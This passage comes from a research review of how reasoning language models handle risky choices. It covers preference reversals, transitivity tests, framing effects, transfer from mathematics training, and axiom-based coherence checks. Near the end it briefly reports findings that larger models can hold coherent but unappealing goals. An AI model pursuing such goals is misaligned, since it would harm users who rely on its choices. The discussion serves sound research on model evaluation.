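| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The inconsistency rate alone means little, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. The direction of the inconsistency is more informative. The second row minus the third is the average of p − q, which would be close to zero for random answers. It was 29.4 percentage points at the lowest settings and 20.1 at the highest, so more reasoning reduced the human pattern by about a third.

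Much of the improvement in the inconsistency rate came from steadier answers. The gap between the rate and the lower bound, which shrinks as a model becomes more decisive, fell from 14.2 to 3.6 points. That accounts for 10.6 of the 17.7 points by which the rate fell. (The lower bound is itself somewhat inflated, because p and q will differ by chance with only ten answers to each question. If both were really 50%, the measured bound would still average about 16%.)

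The models made few mistakes on the eight check pairs, so they could compare bets when one was plainly better. Every model became more consistent at its highest setting, Claude the most and GPT the least.

### Reversals or tie-breaking?

Some of these apparent reversals may be harmless. Suppose a model calculates that two bets have the same expected value, gives both the same price, and always chooses the safer one to break the tie. Then p = 1 and q = 0.5, so its inconsistency rate and lower bound are both 50%, with all the inconsistency in the human direction, even though it has only broken a tie, as OpenAI's o3 did when choosing between options with equal averages.

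The full analysis counts prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, so nearly equal bets could have the same effect. If two-fifths of the pairs had this effect, they would produce the entire 20-point gap at the highest settings. Analyzing the pairs with a clear difference in expected value separately would show how much of the gap is real.

The author calls the paper a work in progress and asks for criticism of its methods. The paper does not measure the effect of reasoning training, since each model had the same training at both settings. The effect of thinking is also hard to isolate, because a company's reasoning setting may change several things at once. At the highest settings, the visible answers were about ten times longer on average, though Gemini's were not.

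Selling prices may also be an odd thing to ask a model for. As described earlier, Qwen3-4B would sell everyday items for less than it would pay for them. Tak and colleagues saw similar trends in other thinking models, and suggest that models trained to be helpful default to fair prices. But this default would lower the selling prices of both bets, so it doesn't explain why the riskier bet gets the higher price.

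### Circular choices

Choices can be inconsistent without any prices. In 1969, Tversky designed sets of gambles that tempt people into circular preferences. One set was:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chances of winning neighbouring gambles are so similar that a person may ignore the difference and pick the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the chances of winning A and E differ too much to ignore, so she may prefer E to A. These preferences violate transitivity, the axiom that rules out such circles. A model that chooses by expected value would always prefer the later gamble in the list, so its preferences would be transitive.

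Transitivity is harder to test when answers vary. As *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, variable answers don't by themselves make a chooser irrational, so a test needs a standard for how much variation to allow. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two:

- Majority standard: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time.
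- Mixture standard: the choices could come from a chooser who draws a complete ranking at random each time and follows it. For up to five options, this means that P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) can't exceed 1 for any three of them.

Neither standard implies the other. If the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 90%, 90% and 60%, the majorities are consistent, but no mixture of rankings could produce them because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. If a chooser instead follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, each ranking is coherent, but the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

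Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, none of which is a reasoning model. The models made 60,000 choices from five sets of gambles. They made each choice in a separate call and answered with a single token, so they couldn't write out any reasoning first. In 600 statistical tests, the researchers found substantial evidence of only 11 violations, ten of the mixture standard and one of the majority standard. All 11 were in the chat or instruct versions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

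This low number is weaker evidence of rationality than it seems. The researchers combined the results for both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble 50% of the time and pass both standards. A model that guessed would also pass. The base models' low number may therefore reflect weak preferences rather than coherent ones.

The main evidence on transitivity in reasoning models comes from Tak and colleagues, who found that it improved with thinking. Their test was not limited to gambles.

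### The same odds in different stories

A gamble set in a story gives a model less of a cue to calculate than one stated only as odds and payoffs. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne wrote seven scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each offered a choice between a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth 0.5 points on average. Each scenario had two versions, one presenting the outcomes as gains and the other as preventing or recovering losses.

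Five models answered each version 25 times. Two of them, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on, were reasoning models. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off. Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 in order of risk. In the table, a positive number means the model took more risk in the loss version, and the largest possible difference is 2.

| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off |
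|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.68 | +1.80 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.56 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.56 | +0.64 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Turning thinking on made little difference to Claude in most scenarios. Payne concludes that models have absorbed human attitudes to gains and losses from language, but the two versions of a scenario often describe different situations. In one version of the championship game, the score is tied, and in the other, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. A coach can play safe in the first and gamble in the second without being inconsistent.

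The seventh scenario, a French translation of the border dispute, is a better test because the situation stays the same. In the gain version, the five models together chose the safe option, negotiation, 67.5% of the time in English and 40.0% in French. All three options have the same average payoff, so switching between them does not lower the expected payoff. But a chooser who cared about risk would have the same reason to prefer one of them in either language.

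Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. Both models then rated the options equally good almost every time, in both the gain and loss versions. But the notation defined each outcome's value as proportional to its size, which made indifference the only correct answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the models' risk attitudes come entirely from the stories.

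### Newer models and irrelevant details

More recent models can be almost unaffected by the wording of a simple gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between 5 to 15 tokens (an invented currency, not pieces of text) for certain and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the order, answer format and wording, and asked about the 11 certain amounts either together or in separate conversations. The table gives the largest shift, in tokens, in the certain amount at which each model switched between the two options. The figures for rewording exclude the least typical fifth of the versions.

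| Model | Rewording | Order | Together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.46 |

The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but by these figures it was the least stable. All four ran at their default reasoning settings, so thinking can't explain the differences. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate expected values, which gives the same answer however the question is asked.

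The models also depart from that habit when the gambles come without a story. When the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at an expected value of $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Opus 5 would give up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise can be coherent, but it means that a test with small sums won't predict choices with large ones.

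The researchers also wrote 13 scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming, transport and the running of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to risk neutral in every scenario except one about a pension fund. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six.

In the pension scenario, a manager chooses between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. In a printed response, Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher average return, then rejected it because a shortfall would harm retired teachers who couldn't make up the loss. That harm is a reason to value pension returns differently from invented tokens, so the choice doesn't contradict a more neutral attitude to risk with tokens. A model that treats pensions like tokens may be easier to predict, but it may also overlook that retirees depend on the money.

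*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their attitude to risk, relative to other models, across very different tasks. Each model's own attitude can still shift a lot. If every model becomes more cautious about pensions, for example, the most risk-tolerant one can keep that rank even though the point at which it switches between the safe and risky options has moved.

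Even these stories state the odds and amounts, so a model can calculate an expected value without being asked to. There seems to be no published test of reasoning models on risky choices that describe the odds only in words, such as "a fair chance" or "unlikely".

### Are separate calls like separate people?

In the experiment on preference reversals, models chose and set prices in separate calls, so no model contradicted itself within a conversation. If a researcher asked one group of people to choose and another to set prices, disagreement between the groups wouldn't prove that any one person was inconsistent. Perhaps each call is like a different person, with its own coherent preferences.

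In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models, including two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. A single ranking with random errors could not explain the models' inconsistent choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better.

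DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the moral dilemmas looked like a mixture of about five rankings. But its answers about city populations also looked like a mixture, of about three rankings. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so some of the city rankings must be patterns of error rather than different points of view.

A mixture of coherent choosers also doesn't easily explain a gap between choices and prices. If the model favours the safer bet in 60% of calls, it should choose that bet about 60% of the time and price it higher about 60% of the time. With p = q = 0.6, the inconsistency rate is 48%, but p − q is zero. The observed gap of 20 points needs another explanation, such as tie-breaking or a change in the mixture when the question changes. Such a change would itself be a failure of procedure invariance, because the preferences the model expresses would depend on how it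 was asked.

In one case, p and q can differ without a reversal in any call, because the two prices also come from separate calls. Suppose 60% of calls value the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $3, while the other 40% value them at $2 and $5. Every call is coherent and p is 0.6. But a randomly drawn price for the safer bet is higher than one for the riskier bet only when the two prices are $4 and $3, so q is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a gap of 24 points. Such a gap requires the calls that value the riskier bet more to value the safer bet less. If the two groups differed only in how cautious they were, the bolder group would value both bets more, and p and q would be equal.

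Asking for the choice and both prices in one conversation would close the loophole, because all the answers would come from the same source. Models might well be more consistent, as they were when Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities together. But a model that can see its earlier answers may make the later ones agree with them. To check for this, half of the conversations should start with the choice and half with the prices. If the safer bet ranked higher whenever the choice came first, the first question could be determining the ranking, even if the answers within each conversation were consistent.

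Consistency across separate calls matters to users even when each call is coherent on its own. A business might ask a model which of two sales leads to pursue, and later ask it in a new session what each lead is worth. If the answers conflict, the business has to deal with the consequences.

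## Does practice on checkable answers produce coherent preferences?

Reasoning models take the gamble with the higher average payoff more reliably than conversational models do, even though their best-documented training rewards something else. Perhaps practice on mathematics and code produces coherent preferences as a by-product. The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check.
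2. This teaches the model a habit of calculating.
3. The habit carries over to choices that have no correct answer.
4. A model that applies one calculation everywhere makes coherent choices.

The published recipes establish the premise about rewards, at least for open models. But they also include preference tuning, grading by another language model and imitation of other models, and any of these could affect how a model handles money. The other three premises are harder to establish.

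### Learning to calculate

Two experiments within mathematics suggest that training teaches models more than the answers to familiar problems or tricks for familiar topics, so there may be a general habit to carry over. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) fine-tuned five base models on problems that shared either a topic or a reasoning approach with the target problems. Sharing an approach helped more in all 40 comparisons, even though the problems that shared a topic were worded more like the targets.

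*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each attempt. Accuracy on real analysis doubled from 0.23 to 0.46, although analysis made up only 6.7% of the training problems. The model also improved on other mathematics benchmarks during reinforcement learning, but not during the earlier imitation stage.

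Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already reach in some of its attempts. This is only a weak objection to the argument, because training can produce a habit even if it teaches the model no new ability. For example, a base model might set up the right calculation in 5 attempts out of 100, and the trained model in 80.

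A more serious objection is that the habit may be to apply practised solutions, sometimes despite what the question says, as happened with the altered puzzles. A model with that habit would calculate when a choice resembled an exercise, and might do something else when it didn't.

### Does mathematical training help elsewhere?

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three versions of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct final answer. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model, with its thinking mode on for one version and off for the other.

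Huan and colleagues then tested every version on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (science, code, planning and medical questions), and on four tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table gives average scores recalculated from the individual results, because the printed average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, 60.0, doesn't match those results.

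| Version of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three averages, while fine-tuning made performance much worse on the tasks that need little reasoning. An audit of more than 20 published models found the same contrast, although those models differ in many other ways.

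The gain outside reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from one test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. A capable base model that scores 10% on such a test may not be giving its answers in the expected form, and reinforcement learning could fix that without improving anything else. The instruction-following score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

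Huan and colleagues' transfer index is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. It is 29.3% for tasks that need little reasoning, but falls to about 5% without the conversational test. The fine-tuned versions' lowest scores, 1.7% and 2.3%, may reflect unreadable answers more than lost knowledge.

Fine-tuning may do harm by pulling the model further from its original state, as the paper suggests, but this explanation is incomplete. The version trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model in the probabilities it gave to each token. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differ most, its internal activations moved almost as far as those of the version fine-tuned on thinking (36.9 against 38.2 on the paper's scale).

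Other results on transfer are mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics brought modest gains on other mathematics tests and less elsewhere. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is good evidence that something general carried over, though a model that needs 32 attempts doesn't yet solve such problems reliably.

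Nearly all of these tests have an answer key, so they show transfer from one kind of checkable problem to another. The argument needs transfer to choices that can't be checked, and the evidence for that is thinner. As described earlier, Qwen3-4B chose by expected value with thinking on, without being told to. Tak and colleagues found that it also showed little loss aversion, which is the tendency to refuse a coin toss unless the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. But turning thinking on doesn't change a model's training. Ge and colleagues compared training stages and found that Olmo 3's preference for the higher average was already strong after supervised fine-tuning.

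Training on correct answers can make a model's probabilities more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting questions made a model less vulnerable to combinations of bets that exploit inconsistent forecasts, although the training didn't target consistency. This is the closest result to the effect the argument predicts.

Even if practice on checkable answers makes a model's forecasts more coherent, it may not do the same for its preferences. Forecasts have outcomes, and a model that moves all its probabilities towards the true ones must also become more coherent, because the true ones obey the rules of probability. Choices between $60 and a gamble have no true answers that would make them consistent with each other in the same way. Training could leave the model cautious in one kind of question and risk neutral in another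 without reducing its reward.

### More robust, or differently motivated?

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives a narrower account of what reasoning training does. The study gave four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. It also tested one of the four, Claude, with thinking off. In the best-known test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. All the models did very well on the standard tests.

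The models did worse on new variations written to mislead them. Claude's published scores average 71% of the available marks with thinking on and 50% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer to toys when asked why.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could already solve such problems, and that reasoning makes it more likely to find the correct solution when the wording is distracting. The example supports their conclusion, but the new test had only 14 questions, and they acknowledge that Claude with thinking off is not the same as a model without reasoning training.

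Every model failed two of the variations. In one, a flower has been moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where its owner should see it on returning. Claude answered that the owner would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the scene. But Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its summary of its reasoning, so applying a practised solution to the wrong problem would explain its error at least as well.

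If reasoning training mainly adds robustness, it should make a model more decisive between gambles, because the model will make the same calculation more often. The training would not give the model a ranking of outcomes that it didn't already have. This agrees with the estimates of Ge and colleagues, in which reasoning models differed from conversational ones much more in decisiveness than in attitude to risk.

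*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps on a task with many acceptable answers. It asked eight models to write new cognitive reflection items, whereas the studies described earlier had models solve them. A valid item needed a tempting wrong answer, one correct answer and wording that did not copy a known item. In half the sessions the models invented their questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions outside the published tests.

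Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The models then explained what had gone wrong and tried again. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. In one case, o4-mini chose the lily-pad question, one of Frederick's original three, after reasoning that it was not part of any cognitive reflection test.

The comparison between types of model is less clear than the paper suggests. It reports that the second attempt brought an average gain of 0.036 for the five reasoning models and 0.111 for the other three, as shares of the four items in each session. But its results for individual models average to a gain of about 0.22 for both groups. On the first attempt, the reasoning models produced valid items 26% of the time and the others 19%, a difference too small to rely on with eight sessions per model. Overall, the results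 show no clear advantage for reasoning models. Three of the eight models also judged the items, and they agreed only moderately with human markers.

This is evidence against a general habit of checking one's work, and it counts somewhat against the argument. It is weaker evidence about gambles, because a common failure in this task was copying, which calculation does not prevent, whereas a question about a gamble gives the numbers to multiply.

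### Rational beliefs and human preferences

A large study of conversational models seems at first to contradict the results for reasoning models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy, and six concerned preferences, such as loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities.

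One preference question has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

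The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, with a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one from each. For each of the four large models, the table shows the number of preference questions it gave mostly human-like answers to and the number of belief questions it gave mostly rational answers to.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
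|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Among older models, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Bini and colleagues conclude that as models become larger or more advanced, their beliefs become more rational and their preferences more human-like.

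None of the 12 models was a reasoning model. The newest were GPT-4o, the Claude 3 models, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, so "more advanced" here refers to steps such as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The trend therefore can't be extended to current systems, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that reasoning models choose by expected value. Greater size and more ordinary training seem to have moved preferences towards the human pattern, so something else must have moved reasoning models away from it. The obvious candidates are the reasoning these models write out and the training that encourages it.

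Bini and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of responses, makes preferences more human-like. They attribute the improvement in beliefs to more data and computing power. Recall could also produce both trends. The models saw the original questions, and published discussions give the correct answers to the belief questions but prominently report what most people chose on the preference questions. A model that remembered the literature better would therefore give more rational answers to the belief questions and more human-like answers to the preference questions.

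Recall can't be the whole explanation, because another experiment used newly generated data. Six of the models forecast the next values of a random series from a chart. The large models' one-step forecasts were close to rational, while the smaller models' forecasts, like people's, overestimated how long recent values would persist. But at five steps ahead, the large models' forecasts had the same error.

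The scoring also mixes coherence with caution. In the two-part question, a response counts as rational only if it takes the certain option both times. Taking the gamble both times is just as consistent, but it is scored as neither rational nor human-like. Every option is worth $1,500 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent in both parts, and even the human pattern would be coherent for her. Using this test on reasoning models would therefore require different sums or scoring.

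The study also tried to correct the models with instructions, which helps show whether calculating depends on habit or knowledge. Telling the models to think as rational investors raised the share of rational answers on the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a four-step recipe for computing expected utility did not help further on the three questions where the researchers tried it. Giving the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. So a conversational model can fail to follow a procedure that is in its prompt. Practice may build the habit of calculating where instructions did not, but nobody has tested this by giving reasoning models the same three questions.

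### A stable ranking or a textbook rule?

The last premise is mathematically true, since always taking the option with the highest expected value satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory. But to do this "everywhere", a model has to recognise when the calculation applies, find the same numbers however the question presents them, and use the result in the same way. The mismatch between the gambles models choose and the prices they put on them suggests that they don't always do this, even when every number is stated.

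A model could make the same choices in textbook gambles whether it has a stable ranking of outcomes that guides all its choices or multiplies payoffs by probabilities whenever a question supplies both. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing the numerical payoffs and keeping the probabilities.

Suppose a model plays the same job seeker throughout a test, and prefers a museum job to a school job and a school job to a warehouse job. The question mentions no salaries. The researcher first offers a choice between a certain school job and a gamble that gives either the museum job or the warehouse job, and raises the chance of the museum job until the model switches to the gamble. If it switches at 60%, the school job is worth 0.6 on a scale where the warehouse job is worth 0 and the museum job is worth 1.

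The researcher then offers a 50% chance of the school job against some chance of the museum job. Either option gives the warehouse job otherwise. A 50% chance of the school job is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a model with a stable ranking should switch when the chance of the museum job reaches 30%. By the independence axiom, the second switching point should always be half the first.

A model that only applies the textbook rule has no payoffs to multiply. Its second switching point should have little to do with its first, and both should shift with the wording and the order of the options. When dollar amounts replace the jobs, the same model should pass easily. A model with a stable ranking should do about equally well with jobs and with dollars. (It might assign its own numbers to the jobs. If it assigns the same ones every time, it has a stable ranking for practical purposes.)

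The nearest published results come from moral choices, which have no standard formula. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether five models' choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. They did in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but the model followed its ranking decisively, choosing the same way at least nine times out of ten, in only 8. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of those eight and followed a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. No model did so in all 12. So at least one model can follow a ranking fairly well without payoffs to multiply, though the results varied with the order of the options and the severity of the situations.

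### Testing coherence directly

Researchers can test a model's choices for coherence directly, without an answer key, instead of inferring coherence from the model's training. In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews argues for checking whether the model's own answers satisfy the axioms used in representation theorems. These theorems show that some well-defined objective would produce a given set of choices if and only if those choices satisfy certain axioms. A violation therefore rules out every such objective. If the choices satisfy the axioms, no further test of the same data can show them to be irrational by that standard.

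One of his three examples concerns shopping. Suppose a model has $10 to spend each day:

| Day | Price of apples | Price of bread | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's purchase and had $2 left for more food, but it didn't. No stable ranking that places more food above less could produce both choices. A standard index measures how serious the violation is by shrinking the budgets in the comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears at 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8, where 1 means full consistency.

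By this measure, coherence doesn't require reasoning training. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 in each of four kinds of budget decision, including choices about risk and food. It did better than people in similar experiments. The test was fairly easy, with two goods and a limited number of budgets. Harder versions might show a difference between reasoning models and others.

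Andrews also proposes using the size of such violations as a penalty in training. This would encourage coherence directly rather than relying on it to emerge from training on mathematics. The penalty would need to be combined with other rewards, because coherent forecasts can still be useless. For example, a forecaster could give every possible combination of tomorrow's weather the same probability, whatever the season, and still be perfectly coherent.

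Preferences, too, can be coherent but bad. A financial adviser that always picked the investment with the lowest expected return would have a stable ranking and could pass every consistency test while ruining its clients. Andrews argues more generally that a model can satisfy all the axioms and still have terrible beliefs and goals. He cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Later tests by Ajayi and colleagues also found substantial incoherence. The axioms can also be too strict. Full expected utility theory forbids preferring known odds to unknown ones, but some people would want a system that faces real uncertainty to have that preference.
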